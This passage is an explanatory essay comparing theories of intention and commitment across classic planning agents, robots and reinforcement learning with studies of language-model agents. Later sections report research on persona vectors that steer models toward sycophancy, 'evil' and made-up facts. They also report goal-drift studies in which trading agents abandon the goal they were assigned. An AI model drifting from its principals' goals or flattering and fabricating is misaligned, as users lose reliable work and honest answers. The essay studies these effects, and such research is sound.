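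Methods add a further difficulty because a method may contain the task it breaks down. For example, a method for tidying the room might be to put one thing away and then tidy the room. In the 1990s, Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved that if such methods are unrestricted, no algorithm can determine for every HTN problem whether it has a solution. Designers therefore often restrict the methods or the order of tasks. These results support Bratman's premise that deliberation takes a lot of time and effort, and they apply even to machines that are much faster than people.

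### Why a planner's output is not yet an intention

The list of four actions does not make Ana leave the house. The same planner could produce plans for ten different mornings, and she can carry out only one of them. One becomes an adopted plan only if another part of the program selects it, acts on it and keeps to it.

Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, use a scheme in which expanding a goal into a plan is one stage, and committing to an expansion, sending it for execution and monitoring the results are others. The agent may later defer or drop the goal. Their planner returns only one plan, so their agent commits to it automatically. But the agent still has a rule for keeping its goal, which is to pursue it until it finishes or formulates a new one. If it takes up a new goal, it puts the old one aside to resume later.

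In one test, the agent piloted a simulated rescue boat. There were 18 survivors around nine islands, the boat had room for two, and waves could knock passengers overboard. When one version of the agent found passengers missing, it formed the goal of searching for them. With unlimited time, it saved many more people than a version without that goal whenever waves covered at least a tenth of the sea. With a limit of 1,000 time steps, the two versions did almost equally well. The experiment shows the value of forming a new goal after discovering a problem, but it doesn't test commitment, because both versions kept and resumed goals in the same way.

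### One option in the 1988 architecture

Bratman and colleagues designed an agent around commitment in 1988. Their architecture stores recipes separately from adopted plans. A means-end reasoner suggests ways to fill in partial plans, and an opportunity analyzer suggests options when the agent's surroundings change. A compatibility filter then compares each option with the agent's adopted plans and passes the compatible ones to a deliberation process, which weighs them and forms intentions. The filter normally rejects incompatible options, but a filter override specifies conditions under which the agent should consider one anyway.

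Suppose Ana works like this, and a friend stops at the kerb and offers her a lift to the library. The opportunity analyzer produces this option, since none of her plans called for it. The compatibility filter rejects it because she can't take both the lift and the bus. But her override includes the condition "saves at least ten minutes", which the lift meets, so her intention to take the bus is now open to reconsideration. Deliberation compares the two and could favour either. If it favours the lift, the lift replaces the bus in her plan, and she still intends to return the book.

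If the friend had suggested coffee instead, the filter would have rejected that too, and no override condition would have applied, so Ana would not have weighed the coffee against the library. In a force model, the attraction of coffee is always part of the comparison, even if it is outweighed.

The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for example, checking only whether two options overlap in time and place. They accept that a quick filter may be "leaky" and let through options that conflict with the agent's plans, or "clogged" and block options that are compatible with them.

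The override is harder to set. Bratman and colleagues give the example of a robot, Rosie, who goes to repair a computer display and brings a new picture tube. If she finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down, reconsidering her plan saves an expensive part. If she finds that the old tube can be repaired, and repair is slightly better than replacement, reconsidering may take more time than the improvement is worth. They call an agent cautious when it reconsiders a plan because of an incompatible option, and bold when it ignores the option. Making Rosie less likely to waste time on reconsideration also makes her more likely to miss a worthwhile change. They argue that no override could be right every time, because an agent disposed to deliberate only when this would lead to a worthwhile change might as well take the new option without deliberating.

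### Agents that choose a method as they go

The 1988 paper was a specification for an agent, whereas the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987, was a working program. It stored beliefs, goals, a library of procedures, and its intentions, which were the procedures it was carrying out. Researchers applied it to diagnosing faults in a space shuttle control system.

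The system could act before its plan was complete. A procedure could contain a goal as one of its steps, and the program looked for a way to achieve that goal only when it reached that step. Such an agent would leave "travel on from the stop" unexpanded until Ana reached the stop. If the bus was late, the program would not have to repair the plan, because the plan did not yet include the bus.

Anand Rao's AgentSpeak(L) (1996) turned this approach into a small programming language. Each plan has an event that triggers it, a context in which it applies, and a body of steps. Ana's two plans for leaving the stop would look like this in words:

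- travel on from the stop : a bus is here → board the bus; ride to the library
- travel on from the stop : it is 11:40 and no bus has come → walk to the library

An intention in AgentSpeak(L) is a stack of partly executed plans. While Ana walks from the stop, the plan for returning the book is at the bottom of her stack, the plan for getting to the library is above it, and the plan for walking is on top. When she arrives, the program removes the two finished plans and continues with the plan for returning the book.

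Programs of this kind are called BDI agents, after beliefs, desires and intentions, but many of them implement only part of Bratman's theory. AgentSpeak(L) treats any plan in progress as an intention and has no built-in check that two intentions are compatible. Unless the programmer prevented it, a program could run one stack that takes Ana to the library and another that takes her to the dentist at the same time. Without looking ahead, Ana might also spend her last coins on the bus and then be unable to pay a fine at the desk, which a planner could have foreseen. Rizzo and colleagues note that an HTN planner can combine its methods into new plans, whereas a BDI agent is limited to its plan library. Some researchers have therefore given BDI agents a planner.

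### Persistent goals

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, tried to define commitment in logic. On their definition, Ana has a persistent goal that something, p, be true if:

1. p is true at some later time in every future that she has chosen to aim for;
2. she believes that p is not true yet;
3. she will keep the goal at least until she believes either that p is true or that it never will be.

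To intend an action is, roughly, to have the persistent goal of having done it while believing that one was about to do it. Because of the belief condition, doing the action by accident does not fulfill the intention.

This definition builds intentions out of goals and beliefs, as a desire-belief account does, instead of treating intention as a basic state, but it also restricts how the goals may change over time. The third condition makes such agents very stubborn. Even if the librarian has renewed Ana's book by telephone, Ana can still return it this morning, so she has to keep trying. Cohen and Levesque called this commitment fanatical and offered a weaker version, in which the goal depends on a further condition, such as the book being due today. Ana may then drop the goal once she no longer believes that the book is due today.

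In the intentions chapter of *Multiagent Systems* (1994), Munindar Singh doubts that any purely qualitative rule can specify how long an agent should persist, because that depends on the advantages and disadvantages of different actions and on how much computation it takes to work them out. If he is right, a logic of commitment can rule out some ways of giving up too early, but designers still need something like the numbers in a force model to decide when the agent should stop.

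### Keeping side effects out

Defining goals by possible futures makes expected side effects count as goals. Suppose Ana believes that the trip to return her library book will wear down her shoes. Her shoes are more worn in every future she has chosen, so by this definition worn shoes are one of her goals. Cohen and Levesque reply that this goal need not persist, because Ana would drop it if she stopped believing that the trip wears down her shoes. But if she never changes this belief, worn shoes can also satisfy the definition of a persistent goal.

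Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, keep an explicit collection of intended outcomes instead. Their approach is easiest to see with four possible mornings:

| Morning | Book returned? | Shoes more worn? |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no |
| C | no | yes |
| D | no | no |

Konolige and Pollack represent an outcome as the set of all mornings in which it occurs. "The book is returned" is {A, B}, and "the shoes are more worn" is {A, C}. Ana believes that B won't happen, which leaves A as the only morning in which the book is returned. If her goals included everything true in A, wearing out her shoes would be one of them. On Konolige and Pollack's account, her collection contains {A, B} but not {A, C}, so she intends to get the book back but not to wear out her shoes. Her intentions are still consistent with her beliefs, because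 she thinks A is possible and A is in {A, B}. The collection also contains the means she has chosen, linked to the ends they serve.

This states Bratman's distinction between means and side effects precisely, but it does not explain why walking is in the collection and worn shoes are not. An agent needs a planner or a stack of plans to put the right entries in. The theory also cannot tell some intentions apart because, as Singh points out, no theory built on such sets can distinguish two outcomes that occur in exactly the same possible worlds.

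### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Pollack and Marc Ringuette (1990) built Tileworld to test the 1988 architecture's trade-off between boldness and caution. In this simulated world, holes appear and disappear on a grid, and an agent scores points by filling them with tiles. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version in which the agent only had to reach the holes. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score available. Bold agents finished their current plan before making another, while cautious ones reconsidered after every step.

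Suppose a hole is 12 steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 2 + 12 = 14 units. A cautious agent plans before every step and needs 12 × (2 + 1) = 36. If nothing unexpected happens, the bold agent can fill 18 holes in the time the cautious one takes to fill 7. But if the hole disappears after the bold agent's first step, it walks the other 11 steps needlessly. If planning took no time, the cautious agent would lose no time by reconsidering and could turn back as soon as the hole disappeared.

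Kinny and Georgeff's results followed this pattern. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents tended to do better when it changed fast, especially if planning took little time. They also tried bold agents that reconsidered when something relevant happened, such as when the hole they were heading for disappeared. These agents did better than agents that ignored everything until their plans were complete, which supports having some kind of override.

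The experiments support Bratman's claim that stability is useful to an agent with limited time, and they show that how much stability is best depends on the environment. They are weaker evidence about people, who can tell when a situation is changing fast and become more cautious. Tileworld agents also had only one kind of goal and faced no temptations.

### Robots steered by forces

Oussama Khatib's method of artificial potential fields (1986) needs no stored sequence of steps. The goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. If d is the distance to the goal, ρ is the distance to the nearest obstacle and ρ₀ is the distance at which obstacles begin to matter, the two forces have these sizes:

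F_attract = k d

F_repel = η (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀) / ρ², if ρ is less than ρ₀, and otherwise 0.

The constants k and η set the strengths of the forces. The attraction weakens as the robot approaches its goal, so the robot slows down as it arrives, whereas Lewin's goals pull harder at close range. The repulsion grows without limit as the robot gets closer to an obstacle. At each moment the robot adds the forces as vectors and follows the resultant, which takes very little computing. If someone pushes a chair into its path, the forces change at once and the robot swerves.

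Now suppose a long wall stands across the robot's path, five metres in front of the goal. Let k = 1, η = 12 and ρ₀ = 2 metres.

| Distance to the goal | Distance to the wall | Attraction | Repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 m | 1.5 m | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 6.0 m | 1.0 m | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5.8 m | 0.8 m | 5.8 | 14.1 |

The robot stops one metre from the wall, where the forces cancel. If someone moves it half a metre to the side, the wall still pushes it straight back, but the goal now pulls it sideways with a force of 0.5, so it returns to where it was stuck and never reaches the end of the wall. It behaves like Lewin's one-year-old at the barrier, because the goal pulls it in a straight line rather than along a route around the wall.

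Ronald Arkin's motor schemas (1989) are small programs that run at the same time to control a robot. Each one detects something particular and produces a vector. One moves the robot towards the goal, another keeps it away from obstacles, and a third might keep it on a path. The robot follows the sum of the vectors. In a typical arrangement, the pull towards the goal has a constant strength, and the push from an obstacle rises steadily as the robot gets nearer. Suppose the pull is 1, and the push from a post d metres away is 4 − d when d is between 1 and 4. A robot heading straight for the post stops three metres away, where the push is also 1.

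Arkin's remedy was a noise schema, which adds a vector in a random direction for a short time. Once noise has moved the robot off the line, the post pushes it sideways more strongly than the goal pulls it back, and the robot slides round the post. Noise helps much less with a long wall, because the robot would have to drift a long way against the goal's pull. Robots that need to get round walls generally also need a map or a planner, and Arkin's architecture had a planner that selected the schemas.

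### Values and options

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, falls between the two designs. Its central quantity is the value of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, often with later rewards counting for less. An agent that knows these values can move to whichever next state has the highest value, much as a robot follows a field.

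The values already reflect the wall, however. Suppose the robot moves on a grid and loses one point per step. The value of a square is then minus the number of steps left on the best route. If the stuck robot is 14 steps from the goal around the end of the wall, its square has a value of −14 and the square beside it on the route has a value of −13, so the robot moves sideways. If the values are correct, it never gets stuck, though partly learned values can mislead it.

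A value function ranks states for one set of rewards. If the library accepts returns only at the town hall today, Ana needs new values, even for streets she knows well. The ranking also contains no steps she could keep when her destination changes.

In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proposed options as a way to add reusable parts. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, writes an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states where the agent can start the option, π is the policy that selects actions while the option runs, and β gives the probability of stopping in each state. For Ana's option of riding the bus, I contains the states where she and a bus are both at the stop. Under π, she boards, sits down and presses the bell at the right time. β is 1 when she reaches the library or the bus breaks down, and 0 otherwise.

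An option resembles an HTN method with a precondition and a body, except that its body responds to each state instead of listing steps. The agent may choose the option because it has the highest value, as in a force model. But if it then runs the option until β stops it, it sticks with the ride much as it would keep to a plan, without comparing the ride with coffee at every street corner.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, ask what an agent loses by finishing its subtasks. They compare agents that complete each subtask before choosing another with agents that choose again at every step. In their grid example, each step costs one point, and the average scores are:

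| | Acts by finishing each subtask | Acts by choosing again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to finish subtasks | −12 | −11 |
| Trained to choose again at every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the committed agent reconsider saves one step, and retraining it to reconsider saves three more. But an agent trained to reconsider does worst if it has to finish what it starts, because it chose its subtasks as if it could leave them. The quality of a choice therefore depends on how firmly the agent will stick to it.

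Liu and Jing still recommend finishing subtasks while the agent explores, because this takes it to places it would seldom reach through separate actions. Reconsidering from above can lower the agent's score in hierarchies with more than two levels, where subtasks can have rewards of their own. The result also doesn't affect Bratman's argument from limited time, because choosing takes the agent no time in this example, whereas in Tileworld an agent lost time whenever it planned.

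### Letting plans compete with impulses

Researchers have built many robots with a planner above and reactive behaviours below. In most of them, the planner simply switches on the behaviour it chooses. Ulam and Arkin, in *Biasing Behavioral Activation with Intent*, wanted a robot in which other behaviours could override the planned one. They worked with QRIO, Sony's small humanoid entertainment robot, which selected its behaviours by their activation levels. These levels depended on internal drives, such as a need for rest or company, and on what the robot perceived. Seeing a face, for example, made it more likely to interact.

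An HTN planner produced a sequence of steps, and each step added a bias to the activation of one behaviour. The size of the bias was

b = m × (sum of all activation levels) / 100,

where m was the priority of the step. Suppose, with invented levels, that "approach the ball" has an activation of 10, "greet" has 60, and nothing else is active. With m = 75, the bias is 52.5, so approaching rises to 62.5 and wins. If something exciting raises greeting to 150, the bias grows to 120, but approaching reaches only 130 and loses. With m = 101, the bias is about 162 and approaching wins again. As long as activation levels aren't negative, a priority above 100 always wins, because the bias alone is larger than all the activation levels put together. A negative m holds a behaviour back, which could keep the robot quiet while its owner watches a film.

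Ulam and Arkin gave the robot QRIO a plan to search for a pink ball, approach it and kick it. As it approached, someone called to it and held up a green ball, which normally made it stop, wave and sit down. When the plan had a priority of 101, QRIO carried on and kicked the pink ball. When the priority was 75, it greeted the person and sat down, then got up, resumed its approach and kicked the ball. These were demonstrations with no success rates, but they show both kinds of behaviour in one machine.

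The plan contains an order of steps and a record of which are complete, which the activation levels lack. Because of this record, QRIO went back to approaching the ball instead of starting its search again. The plan causes action through the bias. At 75, the bias works like an additional desire, since greeting can still compete. At 101, it comes close to excluding competing behaviors, although the program still adds everything up. A programmer can set how strongly QRIO is committed to its plan, but this doesn't show that human commitment is a bias of the same kind.

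They modelled this on the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice's theory that deliberate control biases routine actions without triggering them directly. They also planned that once the robot had learned a sequence, the planner would bias only the first behaviour, once, and the rest would follow without further bias, somewhat as an if-then plan lets a cue trigger an action.

Other hybrids use plans and forces together to steer. Ulam and Arkin describe work by David Payton and colleagues (1990) that fed planned routes directly into a reactive controller, so that a plan could influence the robot's direction while the robot kept avoiding obstacles. Such a robot could get round the long wall without planning for every chair. In Julio Rosenblatt's DAMN architecture, planners and reactive behaviours all vote on the next action, but Ulam and Arkin note that it is hard to decide what a vote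 from each should mean.

### Planning and hierarchical learning in 2025 and 2026

Current HTN planners also use something like a field, but over unfinished plans. A heuristic estimates how much work remains in each partly expanded plan, and the planner tries the most promising plan first. Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, report that the winner of the first HTN track at the International Planning Competition, in 2020, used no such heuristic. At the next competition, in 2023, planners built on the PANDA system's heuristics won every track for tasks in a fixed order.

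Meneguzzi and colleagues then had nine language models write heuristics as short programs and tested them on 180 problems from seven domains. The planner searched fewer partial plans with the best of these heuristics than with two standard ones, on most problems that it could solve with both. If we count the best result from any model on each problem, the models' heuristics solved about as many problems as PANDA. That comparison favours the language models, because nobody knows in advance which model's heuristic will work best on a given problem, and no single model was best throughout. The planner still decomposed the tasks, using methods that people had written.

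Obtaining the parts remains a problem for both approaches. *Discovering Temporal Structure* treats option discovery, the automatic construction of start conditions, policies and stopping conditions, as a separate research problem. Many discovery methods give each option a subgoal, but they then need a way to choose the subgoals. Rizzo and colleagues say that writing a good set of methods for HTN planning can take substantial effort, although researchers have made progress in learning them automatically. Muñoz-Avila and others have built ChatHTN (2025), a planner that uses ChatGPT to break down a task when its library has no suitable method.

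## Do language-model agents have intentions of this kind?

A language model computes how likely each possible next word or part of a word is in a text, adds one of them to the text, and repeats. By itself it only produces more text. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues define a language-model agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompts, carries out the searches or file edits specified in the model's output, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. Suppose Ana gives such an agent access to her library account and asks it to renew her book before noon.

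### Lists, internal states and software

The agent might begin by writing a to-do list: log in, renew the loan, and tell Ana at once if the library refuses. Most people would call this list its plan. Researchers who study the network's internals also speak of planning when the numbers it computes for one word already prepare for a later one. The harness may also contain a plan, if it keeps a queue of steps, marks them as done and requests the renewal only after the login has succeeded.

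An agent can have any one of these without the others. The list may be in the prompt without affecting the agent's behavior, and the harness may enforce a step that the model would have skipped. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, matches Bratman's intentions to an agent's active plans and queued requests. He holds that a model can draft a plan, but the surrounding architecture must adopt it, monitor it and revise it by explicit rules. On this view, the agent's commitment depends on the harness. To find out whether the model contributes any commitment, we have to look at how its lists and internal states affect what the agent does.

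### Do written plans govern what agents do?

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) checked every step of agents' plans, whereas developers often credit agents with planning because the agents complete tasks. The study described 50 tasks in ordinary English, such as stacking blocks or finding beds for hospital patients. Each task had a formal model, hidden from the agents, that stated the preconditions and effects of every action. A program used this model to check whether each step was possible and whether the plan reached its goal. Ten of the tasks had no solution.

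In the offline tests, a language model had to submit a complete plan or declare the task impossible. In the online tests, an agent acted one step at a time and could check the current state at any time, but an impossible action ended the attempt. The researchers tested four models in a total of 1,800 attempts, using six prompting methods offline and three agent designs online.

The best offline combination solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks, and the best online one solved 16. The researchers prove that acting online need not be harder, because an agent can read the task, work out the plan it would have submitted offline, and carry it out within the step limit. The agents seldom worked this way. They checked the current state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, and 84 per cent of their failures on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action.

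Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare the language-model agents they tested to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, which carried out their plans without reconsidering. The comparison may give the language-model agents too much credit, since a bold agent in Tileworld had a plan to carry out, whereas the researchers suspect that these agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. They tested each combination only once, using versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 that had not been trained for long reasoning. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the success rates are a poor guide to the best current agents.

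*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) asked a more direct question, using newer models. Each agent wrote a plan and then worked in a general-purpose loop, with the plan in its prompt but nothing to enforce it. A program counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out all its checkable steps in order, even with other actions in between. On simulated household chores, website tasks and software bugs, agents kept 12 to 45 per cent of their plans, depending on the model and the set of tasks. They kept more on a fourth set, though the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. In the household tasks, agents kept 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 per cent of plans with six or seven.

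These percentages are rough, because it is often unclear whether an action counts as carrying out a step. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34. The judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35.

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference to success. In the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 44 per cent of the time without a plan and 48 per cent with one. When software broke the task into subgoals and gave them to the model in order, it succeeded 84 per cent of the time. Another program reached 92 per cent, but it had more chances because it carried out several plans and picked the best result. The harness can evidently supply much of the follow-through that the model lacks.

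Written plans do have some effect on agents. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 attempts by agents to fix software bugs. The standard instructions told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The researchers removed, altered or repeated this plan. They scored order by the largest share of the phases that first appeared in the right sequence. One agent that first reproduced the bug at step 1, looked through the code at step 5, patched it at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10 scored 0.75, because three of the four phases were in order.

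All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, including models that had followed it poorly. They also had their own habits. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often followed much of the standard procedure without being told to, and Devstral-small still reproduced the bug before patching it when the instructions put reproduction after the patch. Yet both models reproduced the bug less often under a plan that omitted this step than under no plan, so the text did influence them.

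The researchers supplied these plans, so the study is more about following instructions than keeping to one's own decisions. In both studies, though, the written plan works rather like the moderate bias that Ulam and Arkin added to QRIO's behaviours. It makes some actions more likely, but a strong enough habit or a distracting result can still override it.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

An agent that ignores its list might still plan inside the network. The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. When they gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", it normally wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

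The researchers had broken the network's activity down into features, patterns they could associate with particular words or ideas. At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, so that they led sensibly to the new ending.

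*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) generalizes from this case to the criterion that a model plans if it represents a future word in advance and this representation influences the words leading up to that word. *What's the plan?* (2026) separates the two parts of the criterion. In forward planning, a representation of the rhyme forms at the end of the first line, and in backward planning, the model chooses the words in between to make the rhyme fit. The study reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 openly available models, some of them quite small.

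*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) is less favourable. The researchers altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen-3 models, multiplying those for the original rhyme by −3 and boosting those for a different rhyme sevenfold. The larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme. But the words in between did not lead up to it any better, so the models showed forward planning without backward planning.

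Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a reason to doubt even some of the evidence for forward planning. They trained simple classifiers to predict the upcoming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break. This worked in all three families of models they studied, and better in larger models. But a network can contain information without using it, so they also copied activity from one run of the model into another. If a model relies on its activity at the line break to produce the rhyme, replacing that activity with activity from a couplet that rhymes with "day" should make the second line rhyme with "day".

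Only one of more than ten models, Gemma-3-27B, behaved this way. About halfway through its layers, control of the rhyme shifted from the first line's last word to the line break. Five small components of the network were responsible for most of this shift. Replacing the activity at the line break had almost no effect on the other models, whose rhymes continued to depend on the rhyme word itself. This may also explain the Qwen-3 result, since a model can find a rhyme by checking the earlier word when it reaches the point where it must rhyme, as Ana can get off at the right stop by looking at the signs.

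Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B probably do plan their rhymes, but not all models that rhyme well do. Even where this planning exists, it falls short of settling on a word. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, as options can be before a person decides between them. The state also has to last for only a few words. It is more like the preparation that Maslovat and colleagues found in people about to change their arm movements than like an intention to return a book by noon.

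### Directions that raise or lower a trait

Some of a model's internal states look more like forces than plans. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues described a way to find them in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They started from a trait, such as sycophancy, and had a model answer the same questions under instructions that encouraged the trait and instructions that discouraged it. The network's activity at a given layer is a list of thousands of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over the answers that showed the trait and over those that did not, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector, v. To steer the model, they changed its activity h at each step to

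h + αv.

A positive α made the answers more sycophantic, and a negative α made them less so. Steering had the same effect on "evil" and on a tendency to make up facts. Without steering, how far the activity pointed along v before the model answered helped predict how strongly the answer would show the trait. A shift along v during further training was correlated with a lasting change in the model's behaviour.

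Persona vectors partly resemble the forces in a vector model of motivation. A persona vector has a direction and a strength, adds to the model's other activity, and changes what the model does. Persona vectors also have the exact geometry that Lewin wanted but never achieved, since anyone can calculate the angle between the vectors for two traits. But they are directions in a space of network activity, and an angle in that space does not show which way an agent is being drawn in its situation.

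A bigger difference is that what a desire moves someone to do depends on their beliefs about how to satisfy it, as when Ana gives up on the bus at 11:40. If the sycophancy vector worked like a desire for approval, a steered agent should flatter a user who enjoys flattery and argue with one who enjoys an argument. It should also accept some disapproval now to gain more approval later. The main experiments scored separate answers for how strongly they showed the trait, so the results could fit either a desire for approval or a flattering manner. Until someone tests these predictions, it is safer to compare persona vectors to moods or temperaments, which affect what people do without being aimed at anything.

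### Applying the demands on plans

Bratman's demands of consistency, means-end coherence and stability are useful tests here, because an agent can fail them even while its actions look purposeful.

In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' study, between 46 and 64 per cent of the offline plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible step, depending on the prompting method. The task description ruled these steps out, so the plans were inconsistent with information the model had just received. In a person, this might be a fault in her intentions or merely a failure to work out what follows from what she has read. It is hard to tell which it is in a model, because nobody can independently establish what the model believed at the time.

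Failures of means-end coherence were rarer. In 2.5 to 9 per cent of cases, every step was possible but the plan did not reach the goal, as when Ana plans to get to the library without planning to leave the bus stop.

Studies of goal drift test how stable an agent's goals are. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline when it faces competing goals or has been pursuing another goal as a means to an end. Every model tested drifted to some degree, although the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra software support, kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents drift partly because they increasingly continue the patterns already in the text as it grows.

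Newer agents keep to their goals better, but they can still drift when they continue from a weaker agent's history. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents traded shares for an imaginary hedge fund with the goal of maximising its profits. Recent models held to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers started them off with the history of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often carried on drifting. In terms of Anscombe's shopper and detective, these agents used the history more like the shopper's list, as a guide to what to do next. An agent with a stable intention would treat it like the detective's list, as a record of what someone did, and would see that it did not match the goal.

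Reasonable stability also requires giving up when a goal is impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' systems recognised that a task had no solution in only 32 of 360 attempts, though they wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. These failures to recognise impossibility do not quite fit Cohen and Levesque's fanatical commitment, which ends when the agent believes that the goal is unachievable, because the systems seem never to have reached that belief. They also did not keep trying for long, since about nine in ten of the online attempts that missed the impossibility ended with an illegal action.

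Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan in the text every five steps remedied some kinds of drift and helped all four models fix more bugs. People also benefit from reminders, but someone who needed to be reminded of her plan every few minutes would hardly count as having settled on it.

### What completing a long task shows

An agent may work for hours towards one result without intending it. Suppose Ana's agent renews her book after forty steps, and before each step the harness sent the model her request and a record of everything so far. If the model produced a sensible next step for that text each time, the agent would finish the errand without any state of the model lasting from one step to the next. Botvinick and Plaut showed with their coffee-making network that orderly behaviour does not require a stored tree of goals. An agent may also succeed because its model's training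 data contained the solution, which Liu and colleagues suspect is why some models fix familiar bugs.

The Daytona Beach case suggests a better test. Researchers could give an agent two equally good ways to do something, let it choose one, and then delete the record of its choice. If the agent then chose at random, its commitment would have depended on the text. If it stuck to its choice, something other than the text would have to be maintaining the commitment. Researchers could also keep the record and make the other option slightly better, to see whether the earlier choice made the agent less likely to reconsider.

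A commitment that exists in the text may still be a commitment. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up whenever he needs it. They argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up, because the notebook plays the role that memory plays for other people. Similarly, Ana's request and the agent's list might be part of a standing intention that belongs to the model and harness together. But the argument works only if the notes guide action as reliably as memory does, and the agents in Oota and colleagues' study often wrote a plan and then failed to follow it.

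Language-model agents also differ from people in what starts their actions. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, points out that most current agents act only when a request, a schedule or some other event triggers them. Ana has to notice for herself that it is nearly noon. A harness could start her agent at 11:40, but then the timer would be doing part of what her intention does. This is a difference of degree, because people also set alarms and make if-then plans that rely on a cue to start the action.

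### For and against attributing intentions

Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them is a reliable and revealing way to predict its behaviour. On this view, Ana can say that her agent intends to renew the book if that is the best way to predict that it will try another page when the first one fails. Ferreira also holds that we infer agency from patterns of behaviour over time, but he sets a higher standard and warns that a model can reason fluently without durable commitments. His paper is a theoretical proposal from a company that works on such systems, and it reports no experiments.

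Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, puts numbers on behavioural evidence, for use when an autonomous system has caused harm. Roughly, the measures compare how likely the system made an event with how likely it could have made it. If P is the probability of the event given how the system acts, and P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities it could have brought about, then

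agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

Suppose a self-driving car could have made the probability of a collision as high as 0.9 or as low as 0.1, and the way it drove made it 0.2. Its agency is 0.8, so it had a lot of influence, but its intention quotient is only 0.1 / 0.8, or about 0.13. This is evidence that it wasn't aiming at the collision. The measures are useful because they don't require looking inside the system, but for the same reason they can't distinguish a goal from a side effect that always accompanies it. If every way of returning the book wears down Ana's shoes to the same extent, both outcomes get the same score.

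An agent's internal workings are easier to study when its builders have included a store of intentions. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, survey systems that combine learned models with BDI agents. In such a system, a language model might suggest goals or interpret a message, while separate code selects a consistent set of goals and pursues them. Agiollo and Omicini agree with Ricci and colleagues that many builders of language-model agents have slipped into "eliminativism", dropping notions like belief and intention as unnecessary, and they object that this makes for worse engineering. That may be a good reason to build agents with intentions, but it isn't evidence that agents without the separate code already have them.

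Some doubts about whether language-model agents have intentions concern their beliefs. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, observe that telling a language model something does not lastingly change what it takes to be true. If a user writes that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use this for the rest of the conversation, but the next user's conversation will be unaffected. An intention requires beliefs about how to carry it out, and these must last as long as the intention does. For an hour-long task, the text in the model's context can supply them, and many agents have a separate memory for longer periods. The objection is therefore stronger against a model alone than against a whole agent.

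It is harder to tell whether models have desires. On Sinhababu's account, an intention is a desire in the right relation to a belief, so an agent without desires could not have intentions of the human kind. Training gives models lasting tendencies, such as Devstral-small's habit of reproducing bugs. But Sinhababu holds that human desires also direct attention and bring pleasure at the thought of getting what one wants, and a tendency to produce certain text might do neither. Machines can more easily meet Bratman's criteria, because he identifies intentions by their role in further reasoning and action. A harness plays much of that role if it filters out options that conflict with a plan and keeps the plan until there is reason to reconsider.

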